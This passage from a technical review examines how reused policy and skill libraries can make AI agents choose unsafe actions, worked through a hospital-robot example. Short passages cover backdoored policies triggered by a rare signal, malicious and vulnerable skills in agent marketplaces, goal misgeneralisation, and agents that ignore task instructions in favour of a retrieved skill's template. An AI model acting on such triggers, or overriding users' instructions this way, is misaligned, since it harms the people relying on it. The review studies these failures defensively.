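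The upper bound helps find errors in retrieval and ranking, but not gaps in the library. If no stored policy can reach the lever safely, the upper bound falls too, so LEVER may look close to the best achievable result.

Vitenko and colleagues conclude that the library's support is the main bottleneck and that the merging rule matters less. This is plausible, but none of the experiments removes chosen transitions and measures the effect. The evidence is indirect and comes from comparing values of γ, strategies and training budgets.

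Average return, the measure of success here, can be the same for a safe policy and a dangerous one. Suppose reaching the exit quickly gives a reward of 10, reaching it slowly gives 6, and stepping on a hazard gives −10. A policy that exits quickly in four layouts and hits a hazard in the fifth averages 6, the same as a policy that exits slowly in all five. Since a hazard ends the episode, the number of episodes that ended that way would have been easy to report, although five layouts are too few to detect rare failures.

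The hybrid and exhaustive strategies are presumably the ones that need the environment's dynamics for offline evaluation, because they have to score merged policies that nobody has run. A hospital might not be able to use these strategies.

### How far is the new task from the library?

LEVER has no measure of whether its library is good enough for a task. For libraries with successor features, the second theorem of Barreto and colleagues can serve as one. With exact values, it limits the shortfall from the best possible policy to

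2φ_max d/(1 − γ),

where d is the distance from the new task's weights to the nearest library task's weights.

For the hospital robot, counting each close pass as −1 makes both weights positive, and we can then scale them to add up to 1. This scaling doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. The task that gives one point per parcel and deducts two per close pass then has weights (1/3, 2/3). The parcel policy's weights are (1, 0) and the stair-avoiding policy's are (0, 1).

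With γ = 0.99 and at most one event per step, as before, the bound is still almost useless on this scale. The nearest library task is about 0.47 away, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 94. If the engineers add a policy trained for (0.4, 0.6), the distance drops to about 0.09 and the maximum shortfall drops to 19.

The same calculation shows how large a library must be. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 10 for every possible weighting of two features, each task must lie within 0.05 of a library task, and fifteen evenly spaced policies are enough. With three features, the possible weightings fill a triangle, and covering it takes more than a hundred policies. Barreto and colleagues suggest building a library this way, storing a new policy only when its task is further than some threshold from every task already in the library.

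The library may still do well when the distance is large, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A small distance is reassuring only about the listed features. If the new building has wheelchair users and no feature records how close the robot gets to them, the distance could be zero even though the library has no suitable behaviour. For changed dynamics, *Robust Successor Features* (2026) adds further terms to the bound.

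### Building a library that covers every weighting

Spacing policies evenly is wasteful, since one policy may be best for a wide range of weights. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, instead train each new policy on the task where the current library might fall furthest short. They aim to build a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the features.

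The method starts with tasks in which only one feature counts. For the robot, these are the parcel task and the stair-avoiding task. Suppose each policy is optimal for its own task, the robot always starts at the junction from the last section, and u is the weight on avoiding stairs. The parcel policy delivers 9 parcels with 4 close passes, so its value is

9(1 − u) − 4u = 9 − 13u.

The stair-avoiding policy delivers 5 parcels with half a close pass, so its value is 5 − 5.5u. The parcel policy is better until u reaches about 0.53, where both policies are worth about 2.07. Above that, the stair-avoiding policy is better.

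Alegre and colleagues call such a crossing point a corner weight. A theorem they attribute to Cheng (1988) shows that the library's largest shortfall always occurs at a corner, so the method only has to consider those points. It then calculates how large the shortfall could be. No policy can deliver more than 9 parcels or have fewer than half a close pass, because the stored policies are optimal on those counts. A policy that achieved both would be worth 9 − 9.5u, or about 3.93 at the corner. The possible improvement is therefore 3.93 − 2.07 = 1.86.

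The method next trains a policy for u ≈ 0.53. If that policy delivers 8 parcels with one close pass, it has a value of 3.2 at that weighting, and its value line crosses the old ones at two new corners. The method repeats this until no corner has room for improvement. Alegre and colleagues prove that the library is then complete and that GPI on it gives an optimal policy for any weighting, with no further training. If the engineers stop early, the shortfall still has a known limit.

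In simulations, the method needed few policies. In one test, a submarine collects treasure in a 10×11 grid and loses points as time passes. With only three trained policies, GPI could reproduce every policy in the complete set. In another test, with a simulated robot arm and neural networks, five policies were enough, while competing methods still performed worse with three times as many.

One competing method always trained a policy for the reward on which the existing library did worst. It stopped improving early in all three test environments. In the submarine grid, once it had solved the hardest task, its worst-case score couldn't rise further, so it learnt no policies for the other tasks.

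The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the agent can observe, that the dynamics don't change, and that the learning algorithm solves each training task optimally. If the algorithm only comes within some error of the optimum, the guarantee holds only to within the same error. Optimality here means optimal on average over the starting states used in training. All the training happens before deployment and requires an environment to train in, so this approach prevents gaps in a library but can't repair them when the library is reused.

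A complete set can also leave out the policy that a hospital with a limit on harm would want. Suppose a third policy delivers 6.5 parcels with two close passes. For every u, either the parcel policy or the stair-avoiding policy has a higher value, so the third policy never enters the set. But if the hospital allows at most two close passes, it can't use the parcel policy, and the stair-avoiding policy delivers only five parcels, so the excluded policy would have been the best of the three. The hospital could alternate between the other two and meet the limit on average, but some runs would then have four close passes.

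### Recognising when the library isn't good enough

*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) uses bounds on the best achievable performance in a new task to decide whether stored policies are good enough or the agent should learn a new one. According to Alegre and colleagues, the paper's upper bound is equivalent to the one in the example above.

The original task gives one point per parcel and deducts two per close pass, so the best stored policy is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Combining the best parcel count with the lowest number of close passes gives an upper bound of 9 − 1 = 8. The bounds that Kim and colleagues calculate separately for each action are tighter here and would lower it to 6. The engineers therefore know that they lose at most four points by using the stored policies, or two with the tighter bound. They can use the library if they accept a loss of four points,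 but they can't be sure it is good enough if they accept only one.

The upper bound is valid only if the stored policies are optimal for their own tasks. Suppose the parcel policy delivers 9 parcels because training stopped too early, and a better one could deliver 12. The true upper bound is then 12 − 1 = 11, so the possible loss is seven points instead of four, and the library looks more complete than it is. LEVER's library deliberately includes average and weak versions of each policy, and their values would not be suitable for this calculation.

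The bound also requires the new weights, the same linear features and unchanged dynamics. Like the GPI theorem, it covers only return, so a gap of zero doesn't mean the robot will stay within a limit on close passes.

Even a reliable warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. Nemecek and Parr's agent can learn a new policy when the library has no adequate one. Strict inference-time reuse rules this out, so the hospital would need a fallback, such as leaving the robot in its bay and asking a porter to make the delivery.

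### Zero-shot learning from narrow data

A missing entry in a value table is visible, but a neural network gives a value for every action, including actions that never appeared in its training data. Gaps in a behavioural foundation model therefore don't show up in its output.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) studied the effect in forward–backward (FB) models, a common type of behavioural foundation model. During training, an FB model updates its estimate for one step using the action that currently looks best in the next step. If the data doesn't contain that action, an overestimate of its value goes uncorrected and spreads to earlier steps. In maze tasks, the model's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, while the actual returns stayed low.

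Jeen and colleagues changed the training method to lower the values of actions outside the data, for all tasks at once. In one maze, they removed every leftward movement from the dataset but left enough information to reach two goals. The conservative model, trained with the changed method, reached both goals, while the ordinary model reached neither.

Jeen and colleagues then tested 17 tasks in four simulated environments, with datasets cut to 100,000 transitions. The ordinary model averaged 99 and the conservative one 148. The ordinary model scored 256 with the full datasets, so the correction made up for about a third of the loss from using less data. The correction didn't reduce performance on the full datasets, where the conservative model scored 267. When the small dataset came from random actions, almost every method did poorly, and they conclude that it didn't contain enough information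 to learn useful policies.

Data from controllers that pursue a single task is closer to what an organisation would have in its logs. On datasets of this kind, the ordinary model scored 10% as much as a standard offline method trained for the task. The conservative version achieved 6.8 times the ordinary model's score, or about two thirds of the standard method's. The models were tested on the task the data came from, and a new task would presumably be harder.

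Narrow data can also make a model choose the wrong policy from those it has learnt. To find the task vector, an FB model averages over a sample of states with known rewards, so regions with more data have more influence. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a ring-shaped world where most of the data is near the inner edge. The usual calculation blurred the shapes of three reward patterns.

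The method searches for a better task vector without retraining the model. For each candidate, it estimates how often the resulting policy would visit each recorded state, relative to the policy that produced the data. It uses these ratios to estimate the new policy's return from the dataset, so states without data don't contribute to the estimate.

On 16 simulated control tasks, the average return rose about 6%, from 592.5 to 627.2. On a harder benchmark of navigation and object handling, the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.47, but it fell in three of eight settings. The improvements are fairly small, and the data for the 16 control tasks had high coverage, so those results provide little evidence about performance with narrow data.

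Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that if a task needs long stretches of behaviour outside the data, their correction "can only trade off conservatism and performance". If no policy had recorded the detour in the two-row grid, a method that keeps to recorded actions would send the robot across the landing. A less cautious method might send it up to the top row, but only on a guess about what is there.

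## How do biases in the library lead to unsafe choices?

Library bias is a systematic slant in what engineers trained the policies to do, which policies they kept, or how they described them. It can make a dangerous action look good and lead the robot to choose it, even when the library contains every move the robot needs and there is an estimate for every action.

### Harms that no feature records

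Suppose the engineers in the old hospital recorded two features, how many parcels the robot delivered and how often it passed close to the stairs, but not how often it came within half a metre of a person. The robot can now take a ward corridor, where patients walk about, or a service corridor.

| Route | Parcels | Close passes to the stairs | Passes near a person (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
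| Ward corridor | 8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Service corridor | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot scores one point per parcel and loses two for each close pass to the stairs. This makes the ward corridor worth 7 and the service corridor 5, so the robot takes the ward corridor. If the managers would also deduct a point for each pass near a person, the ward corridor's true value is 1 and the service corridor's is 4.5.

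The managers can't correct this by changing the weights. The difference between the two routes is

(8 − 6)w₁ + (0.5 − 0.5)w₂ = 2w₁,

so the ward corridor wins whenever a parcel is worth anything at all. More generally, two actions with the same successor features have the same value under every possible weighting, however different the harm they cause.

A recorded feature can substitute for a missing one if the two usually occur together. If people in the old building mostly gathered by the stairs, a heavier stair penalty would have kept the robot away from the people too. In a new building with its waiting room far from the stairs, that penalty would not keep the robot away from the people waiting there.

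Engineers may be able to add the feature later. If the old logs include people's positions, engineers can count the close passes and estimate the missing successor features without new trials. They can't do this if the robot's sensors never distinguished a person from a trolley.

### Records without accidents

Even when the engineers have the right feature, the data may contain no examples of the harm. Careful organisations prevent accidents, so their logs contain few of them. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone stopping a robot just before it hits an obstacle. They call the last recorded state safe but infeasible, because nothing has gone wrong yet but no action available to the robot can prevent the crash.

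For example, a hospital robot moving at 2 metres per second is half a metre from the top of the stairs. Its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second each second, so it needs a metre to stop. A porter catches it before it falls, so the log records another shift without a fall.

One family of safe learning methods tries to identify these states by calculating the worst condition the robot would later reach if it acted as safely as possible. Let h(s) be −1 in a safe state and 1 in an unsafe one. The danger value of an action is then

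Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min_{a′} Q_h(s′, a′)},

and a positive value means that the robot can no longer avoid harm. If every recorded state is safe, a value of −1 everywhere satisfies the equation, so the top of the stairs looks as safe as the charging bay. If the data includes the fall, which has a value of 1, the warning spreads backwards. With γ = 0.99, a state one step before an unavoidable fall gets −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98, and a state two steps before gets about 0.96.

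Xue and colleagues propose a method, PROCO, that supplies the missing accidents from written knowledge and a learned model:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the hazard, then writes a function that labels states as unsafe. Its instructions are to be overcautious, so that states close to a hazard also count as unsafe.
2. PROCO checks the function against up to 100 real unsafe examples, all of which it should catch, and against the safe data, where it should raise neither too many alarms nor too few. If the function fails, the language model tries again.
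3. PROCO trains several models of the dynamics on the logs and uses them to simulate short continuations of recorded situations, with some random noise in the actions.
4. It keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation and trains the danger values on them. Where the dynamics models disagree about the next state, it assumes the worst of their predictions.

PROCO was tested on 17 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments, after all unsafe data was removed from the training sets. It was combined with LSPC, CAPS and FISOR, three existing methods for learning safe policies from fixed data.

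| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost, alone → with PROCO | Average reward, alone → with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

This is a large improvement, but "safe" here means a cost of at most 1 after dividing by ten. That apparently allows ten unsafe steps per episode, although the stated goal is none. The best combination still averaged about six. Rewards also fell by half or more. Some of the lost reward had presumably come from breaking the rules, but a hospital might find the remaining performance too low to be useful.

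PROCO also depends on things a biased library may lack. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the checks in step 2, so an organisation needs at least a few records of real violations. Somebody also has to think of each hazard and describe it, and a description of the stairs doesn't protect patients in the corridor. Results were less safe with DeepSeek R1 than with two other language models. Because PROCO trains a new policy, engineers would have to use it while building the library, before anyone reuses the contents.

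### Keeping the wrong policies and describing them badly

Engineers rarely keep every policy they train, and selecting policies by return can make a fault more common in the library than it was among the candidates. Suppose they train ten delivery policies. Four save time by passing close to people and deliver 9 parcels per shift, while the six careful ones deliver 8. If the engineers keep the three policies with the highest return, all three will pass close to people. This happens even when the returns are measured correctly, because the reward doesn't take people into account.

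Descriptions are another source of bias, because the texts that LEVER searches describe what the engineers wanted and may not describe how the policy turned out. A policy described as avoiding stairs may come from a training run that stopped too early, or it may avoid only the kind of stairs in the old building.

Today's libraries for language-model agents have the same problem. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools by software called a harness. Its library consists of skills, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent typically reads each skill's name and description, then opens the ones that seem relevant. The model still decides how to carry out the instructions, so a skill is not a full policy, but the agent chooses it by its description, usually without testing it first.

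*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected for each task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. But on 13 of the tasks, the skills lowered the average result, by up to 7.4 percentage points. Some of these skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, some replaced the model's better default approach, and others sent the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues attribute this to skills that prescribe one correct procedure without specifying when it doesn't apply. They also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain may be smaller for tasks in general.

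An agent in ordinary use has to find its own skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made 84 of the SkillsBench tasks gradually more realistic. The model Claude Opus 4.6 gave these results:

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert-selected skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Expert-selected skills, the agent decides which to load | 51.2% |
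| The same, mixed with irrelevant skills | 43.5% |
| The agent searches about 34,000 skills, including the expert-selected ones | 40.1% |
| The agent searches about 34,000 skills, without the expert-selected ones | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared even though the model stayed the same. In the hardest search condition, two other models did slightly worse than with no skills. Kimi K2.5 scored 19.8% rather than 21.8%, and Qwen3.5 scored 19.7% rather than 20.5%. With three runs per task, these differences are about five runs and two runs out of 252, so they could easily be chance. The evidence for the loss of benefit is much stronger than the evidence that retrieved skills make weaker models worse.

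The same skill can also work well for one system and not another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared nine combinations of model and harness and found that on 36.78% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Part of that must be noise, since even a useless skill would probably seem to help some combinations and hurt others by chance. But part of it is real, because the records of the agents' work show that some struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedure. Testing a skill with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will affect another.

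Cheng and colleagues also examined the relevance ranking by comparing, for 23 tasks, the skill supplied with the benchmark and the five most relevant ones from public marketplaces. A lower-ranked skill beat the top-ranked one in 23.19% of the comparisons. Ranking the same skills by whether they supported the specific operations the task required raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. The gain is modest and based on few tasks, but it shows that the relevance ranking had missed something useful. One general reason, given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), is that a skill can be about the right subject but unusable because its preconditions aren't met in the current state.

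A larger library makes the choice harder. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports one controlled experiment in which an agent picked the right skill 96–98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% from a library of 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy or adding instructions for telling similar ones apart reduced the problem.

Even an exact match doesn't always help. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) gave a web agent procedures for finding economic figures on official websites. The correct procedure raised the success rate from 41.0% to 49.3% over 300 runs. 46 failures became successes and 21 successes became failures, though some of those changes would have happened between any two runs. When the agent had to retrieve procedures from the whole library by name and purpose, gains on tasks with a direct match were offset by results on tasks with only an approximate match.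 Official websites often list several series with similar names but different units or dates, so an agent that follows a nearly right procedure can return a wrong number that looks correct.

The most worrying result for safety may come from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which tested 98 public skills for software engineering. Some lowered performance by up to 17.0 percentage points because the agent followed the skill's template and ignored explicit instructions in the task. The agent might also ignore a user's safety rule if it conflicts with the template. However, these experiments measure whether agents complete tasks, so they don't show how often a retrieved skill leads to actual harm.

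### Audits of published skills

Skills can also have security problems that a test of task success misses. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports an automated scan of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The most common were ways for data to leak out or for the agent to gain more access than it should have. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to be vulnerable as those with only instructions. On a sample of 200 skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it detected 82.5% of the real problems.

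Estimates of how many skills are malicious, rather than just vulnerable, vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about 0.16%. It also cites Cisco's count of more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace, about 20% of the skills there at the time. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate scan of ClawHub that confirmed 76 cases, but the researchers didn't have time to check every alarm by hand.

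These studies looked at different collections and used different standards of proof, so none of their figures can serve as a general rate. According to *Context Matters* (2026), marketplaces now scan their own skills automatically, and the high share of alarms could mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms. An average can't settle which is true of a particular library, so an organisation has to examine the skills it plans to use.

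### Why agreement among policies is weak evidence

Acting only when several policies choose the same action is a safeguard that works well if their mistakes are independent. But policies in one library often share training data, simulators, rewards and engineers, so they can make the same mistakes.

Suppose three policies judge whether corridors are safe, and each wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a dangerous corridor only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose 8% of dangerous corridors have glass doors, which never appeared in training, and all three policies approve every such corridor. Each policy's overall error rate on dangerous corridors is still 10%, so testing the policies separately wouldn't reveal the difference. But all three now approve a dangerous corridor about 8% of the time, eighty times as often.

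If one corridor in twenty is dangerous, a corridor approved by a single policy still has about a 1 in 190 chance of being dangerous. Approval by all three policies would lower that chance to about 1 in 19,000 if their mistakes were independent. With the glass doors, approval by all three lowers it only to about 1 in 240, so the two extra approvals make little difference.

A vote would have failed in one case from the PROCO experiments. Xue and colleagues trained six existing methods on the accident-free data, including simple imitation of the recorded behaviour and methods that estimate costs pessimistically. All six exceeded the cost limit on 13 of the 17 tasks. The failure rates are too high to tell how strongly the failures were correlated on individual tasks, but the shared data is the obvious reason such different methods did so badly.

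A library can also contain duplicate entries. Cheng and colleagues removed skills with identical text from their collection, which reduced it by about 7%, from 40,412 to 37,596. This check would have missed lightly edited copies. *Technical Report* notes that attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names and accounts. If an agent finds three skills that recommend the same step, all three may come from one author.

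Varying the training data would help more than adding policies. The engineers could train some policies in other buildings, use a different simulator or ask another team to write the reward. They could also keep an independent safety check, such as a distance sensor connected directly to the brakes.

### Competent policies with the wrong goal

A policy can work perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the policy keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

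The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in training the agent earned the same return whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end.

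The hospital could have the same problem. If every ward in the old building had a blue door, a delivery policy may have learned to look for blue doors. If the blue door in the new building leads to the stairs, the robot would steer smoothly around people and trolleys but still drive straight to that door.

Neither this policy's description nor its training return would reveal the error, and other policies from the old building may have learned the same shortcut. To look for the shortcut before deployment, engineers first have to suspect that colour might matter. They can then test for it if they can move the doors in a simulator or find old logs in which a ward had a different colour.

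Someone may also corrupt a policy on purpose. Such a policy behaves normally until a rare signal appears, then does something harmful. Ordinary tests don't include the signal, so a corrupted policy can score the same as a sound one, however often the tests are repeated. It helps to know who trained each policy and on what data, protect stored files from changes, and limit what any policy can do without outside approval. The malicious skills in public marketplaces show that attackers already use shared libraries to reach other people's systems.

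### Transferring policies under a cost limit

If the library does record a harm, engineers can put a limit on it during transfer. Feng and colleagues state the new task as

maximise V_r^π(s₀) subject to V_c^π(s₀) ≥ τ,

where V_r is the expected return from the starting state s₀ and V_c is the expected total of a safety score. The score is 1 minus the cost of each step, so a high total is good, and τ is the lowest total that the user accepts. Both the reward and the safety score must be weighted sums of the same features, r = φ · w_r and c = φ · w_c.

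The combined policy then chooses

π(s) = argmax_a max_i { Q_r^{π_i}(s, a) + λQ_c^{π_i}(s, a) }.

This is generalised policy improvement with a weight λ on safety. Feng and colleagues estimate λ by repeatedly picking the library policy that looks best under the current λ and then adjusting λ.

At the junction from the earlier example, the parcel policy gives 9 parcels and 4 close passes, and the stair-avoiding policy gives 5 parcels and half a close pass. If the limit is one close pass and the penalty is λ per close pass above it, the policies are worth 9 − 3λ and 5 + 0.5λ. The right penalty minimizes the larger of these two values, which happens where they are equal, at λ ≈ 1.14.

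Their main proposition compares the combined policy with the best policy that respects the limit. It doesn't compare return and safety separately, but a single score, V_r + λ(V_c − τ). The combined policy's possible shortfall on this score grows with

- the distance between the reward weights of the new task and those of a library task;
- the distance between their safety weights, after multiplying each by its own correct price;
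- the error in the estimated price, and the difference between the correct prices of the two tasks;
- the error ε in the stored values, multiplied by 1 + λ.

The proposition does not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit, because extra return can offset a violation in the combined score. At λ ≈ 1.14, the lobby under the parcel policy and the corridor under the stair-avoiding policy both score about 4.43, so the rule could select the lobby, which involves four close passes.

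The method for finding the penalty λ also assumes that at least one policy in the library, or a random mixture of them, meets the limit. If the hospital allows only a quarter of a close pass, neither policy qualifies. Every increase in λ then makes both look worse, so λ grows without end. The method therefore fails when every policy in the library is too dangerous. The calculation also leaves out any harm that no feature records, because no weights w_c can express it. If the weights for a recorded harm are unknown, the agent has to learn them from experience in the new task.

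### Penalising variable returns

Feng and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one, risk-sensitive transfer. It also uses successor features, but it treats the variance of the return as a measure of risk. A common way to write such an objective is

E[G] − (β/2)Var[G],

where G is the return and β sets how much the user dislikes variation. If a robot loses 100 points when it falls and falls once in 200 trips, the falls lower its average return by only 0.5 but add about 50 to the variance. With β = 0.1, that costs another 2.5 points, so the agent would accept a somewhat slower route that avoids the risk.

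Variance doesn't capture every kind of harm. A robot that brushes past the same patient on every trip has perfectly predictable returns, so this objective adds no penalty. That is one reason Feng and colleagues prefer an explicit limit. The objective can also penalise harmless variation, such as an occasional shift with many more parcels than usual.

The variance estimate, like the penalty in constrained transfer, depends on data about harm. If one trip in 200 ends in a fall, there is a 61% chance that a log of 100 trips contains no falls. The estimated variance from falls would be zero, and risk-sensitive transfer would treat the dangerous route as safe. More data wouldn't help if the engineers left falls out of the reward.

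### Switching policies when the limit changes

A hospital might allow two close passes per shift at night but only one during visiting hours. CAPS, one of the methods in the PROCO experiments, can adjust to such changes in the limit without retraining. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy for high reward, one for low cost and optionally several in between. At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS discards the proposals whose predicted cost would take the total over the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward.

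Suppose the limit is two close passes and the robot has already made one. A fast action would add 1.5 more on average, a moderate one 0.8 and a slow one 0.3. CAPS rules out the fast action and probably takes the moderate one. If the limit were 1.5, only the slow action would be left. At a limit of 1.2, no action is expected to stay within the limit, so CAPS takes the slow one, which brings the expected total to 1.3.

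The cost predictions assume that the agent follows the lowest-cost policy after this action. A library therefore needs such a policy and accurate cost values for it, and getting these requires logs that record the cost of each step. Chemingui and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for perfect cost values and say it extends to values with limited errors.

In experiments, one version of CAPS was safe on 34 of 38 simulated tasks, and using two policies often worked nearly as well as using more. CAPS did noticeably worse when its policies were separate networks than when they shared most of one network. This matters for a library whose policies come from different projects, although policies that share a network may also share its faults.

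On the accident-free data of Xue and colleagues, CAPS was safe on only one of 17 tasks. The limit there was stricter and many details differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But PROCO raised the number to 12 on the same tasks, which suggests that missing examples of harm were a large part of the problem. Without such examples, the cost predictions are too low, and CAPS allows dangerous actions.

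An older method uses a single policy that takes the limit as an input. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train it on data from several agents, each acting under a different limit. They prove that its value estimates have a bounded error for any limit between the lowest and highest training limits, if the training limits are evenly spaced and the values have a suitable mathematical form. The error shrinks with more training limits. The theorem doesn't apply if the hospital trained its agents under limits of two to five close passes and now wants at most one.

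## What happens when the environment or the other agents in it behave differently?

The cost limits in the last section only help if the robot's actions have the same results as in training. In the new building, slippery floors, glass walls or a second robot can change those results, and a stored value that was exact in the old building is then wrong.

### Which part of the setting has changed

Wibowo and colleagues derive their five kinds of distribution shift from a single step of interaction. The probability of a step is a product of five factors,

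p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′),

where o is the robot's observation and r its reward. A shift has occurred only if the rule behind at least one factor is different. Obstacles that move one cell at every step are not a shift, even though the robot sees something new each time. If they start to move two cells, the dynamics have changed.

Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a ward hatch just before the top of a flight of stairs. It starts to brake 1.5 metres from the stairs. In the old building, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second each second, so it stops after one metre, with half a metre to spare. In the new building, it could fall for several reasons:

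- The dynamics have changed. On a polished floor the brakes are half as effective, so the robot needs two metres to stop and reaches the stairs at 1 metre per second.
- The observations have changed. A glass wall makes the sensor overestimate distances by 0.6 metres, so the robot starts to brake with only 0.9 metres left.
- The other agents have changed. Staff in the old building stepped out of the robot's way, but visitors in the new one don't, and the robot swerves towards the stairs to get past them.

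The accidents look much the same but need different fixes. Better tyres would help on the polished floor but not with the glass.

Wibowo and colleagues don't give other agents a separate category, because the classification depends on whose decisions are modeled. If engineers model only the robot's decisions, the visitors are part of its environment, and a change in how they walk is a change in the dynamics. If the model includes everyone's decisions, one of the decision-makers may behave differently while the building works as before.

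Two changes can also hide each other. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so a check of its observations finds nothing unusual until it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

A policy that works under one kind of change may fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in a grid world, changing one component at a time, and no algorithm did best under every change. None of the published studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the sensors or in how the policy runs on its hardware. A library entry described as "robust" is therefore hard to interpret unless the description includes the changes its developers tested.

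### A stored value on a polished floor

Just before it has to brake, the robot can also turn into a longer corridor that avoids the stairs. The task gives 10 points per parcel delivered and deducts 50 per fall. The longer corridor takes more time, so its one delivery counts as 0.7 of a delivery after discounting.

| Route | Stored parcels and falls | Stored value | Parcels and falls on the polished floor | True value |
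|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1 and 0 | 10 | 0 and 1 | −50 |
| Long corridor | 0.7 and 0 | 7 | 0.7 and 0 | 7 |

GPI compares 10 with 7 and sends the robot towards the stairs. The engineers included falls as a feature, but the stored number of falls is 0, so a penalty of any size has no effect. Changing the weights can correct for a new reward, but it can't update the stored number of falls when the floor changes.

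The GPI theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because the wrong stored value counts as an estimation error of 60 points. The library contains the right behaviour, and the robot could take the long corridor without any new training, but the old value makes the other route look better.

### Values that include the dynamics

*Robust Successor Features* proposes a way to update stored values for new dynamics as well as new rewards. It assumes that the probability of each transition is a weighted sum of known patterns,

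P(s′ | s, a) = f(s, a, s′) · p,

where f contains the patterns and the weights p are not negative and add up to 1. One pattern might describe a dry floor and another a wet one. For each policy, the library stores a table τ(s, a) with one entry for every combination of transition pattern and reward feature. The estimated value in a new setting is then

Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w,

with p for the new dynamics and w for the new reward. When the dynamics are the old ones, this gives the same values as ordinary successor features.

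When the new dynamics differ from the old ones, the calculation is exact only for the first transition. It adds the expected reward of one step under the new dynamics to the discounted value of all later steps under the old dynamics.

Suppose each of the robot's steps lasts half a second and the engineers have correctly entered the weights for a polished floor. The calculation for going straight on starts with half a second of braking on that floor, which slows the robot to 1.5 metres per second and leaves it 62.5 centimetres from the stairs. The rest of the calculation uses the old floor, on which the robot would need about 56 centimetres to stop. The route therefore looks safe, with about 6 centimetres to spare, but on the real floor the robot would need 112.5 centimetres. Half a second later, the same calculation shows the fall, but by then the robot has passed the turning.

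The error also appears in the method's guarantee, which adds terms for the dynamics to Barreto and colleagues' bound on the shortfall from the best possible policy:

2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max × min_j ( ‖w − w_j‖ + κ_j‖w_j‖/(1 − γ) ) + γφ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ)² × max_j κ_j + ‖w‖ρ ].

Here w_j are the reward weights of library task j, and ρ is the largest error in the stored tables. The mismatch κ_j is an upper limit on the total difference between the next-state probabilities of library task j and those of the new setting. It is 0 if the dynamics are identical and can't exceed 2. If every κ_j is 0, the bound covers only changes in reward, as before.

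A small change in the environment can make the possible shortfall large. If an action that always succeeded now succeeds 99.5% of the time, the probability of success has fallen by 0.005 and that of failure has risen by 0.005, so κ is at least 0.01. With γ = 0.9, an unchanged reward, exact tables, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the part with the minimum adds 2 to the possible shortfall and the part with the maximum adds 18. Returns in this case can only range from −10 to 10, so a possible shortfall of 20 means there is no guarantee.

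A single library task with a similar reward and similar dynamics is enough for the part of the guarantee with the minimum. The part with the maximum depends on the library task whose dynamics are least like the new setting, because any library policy can supply the highest value and so determine the action. A policy trained on carpet can weaken the guarantee for a polished floor, even if the library also has ten policies from polished floors. Engineers might get a better guarantee by removing the carpet policy.

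### How well it worked on a small grid

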